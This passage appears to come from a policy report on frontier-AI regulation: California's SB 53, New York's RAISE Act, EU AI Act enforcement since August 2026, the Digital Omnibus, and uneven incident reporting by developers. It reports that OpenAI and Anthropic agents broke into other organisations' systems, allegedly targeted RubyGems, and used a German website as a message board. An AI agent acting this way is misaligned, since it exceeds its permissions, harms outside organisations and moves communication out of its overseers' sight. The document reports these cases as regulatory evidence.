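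In the United States, the main laws on frontier models come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, has similar aims and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

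California's law defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. This largely excludes harm that accumulates gradually without any one incident, such as millions of workers each losing some of their wages. A 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, also found that rules of this kind have no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

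### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

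A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. Suppose a safety test costs it €20 million and saves it an average of €5 million in lost business, for a net cost of €15 million. The fine makes the test worthwhile if skipping it carries more than a 5 percent chance of being fined (15/300). The fine doesn't have to match the harm, but the company has to believe that inspectors might catch it skipping the test.

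On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission asked leading developers how they protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

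In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) calls the requests an investigation and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. The published accounts describe no fine or recall so far.

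These first steps follow the Code's priorities and concern the security and control of individual models. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Office has asked about shared errors, lost skills or the combined effects of several models.

The EU has meanwhile amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, on which the European Parliament voted in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Gao (高, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the package postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and the rules for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Hiring tools are in the first group, so the rules most relevant to automated hiring will apply more than a year after the Commission began enforcing the rules on frontier models.

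From December 2, 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok's production of such images as an example of systemic risk. The ban applies regardless of how advanced a model is. The package weakened the Code as well. Schwab and colleagues report that it removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on companies that hadn't signed it.

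### Have the duties changed what companies do?

There is some thin evidence that these duties have had an effect. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. The Commission may have known about the break-in before it received the report. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post.

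OpenAI did not report two other cases. In one, independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm a claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other case, agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to count.

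In September, OpenAI announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour. The law may have contributed, but employees, journalists and outside researchers were also pressing the company. Companies have complied unevenly with a simpler duty, to publish a summary of their training data. Euractiv reports that the Commission had to question more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the summary.

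Any changes the law brings about might also reach users outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, so customers elsewhere gain little. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so everyone gets the safer version because making a separate model for each market is expensive. Comparing a developer's safeguards in Europe and elsewhere would help show which view is right.
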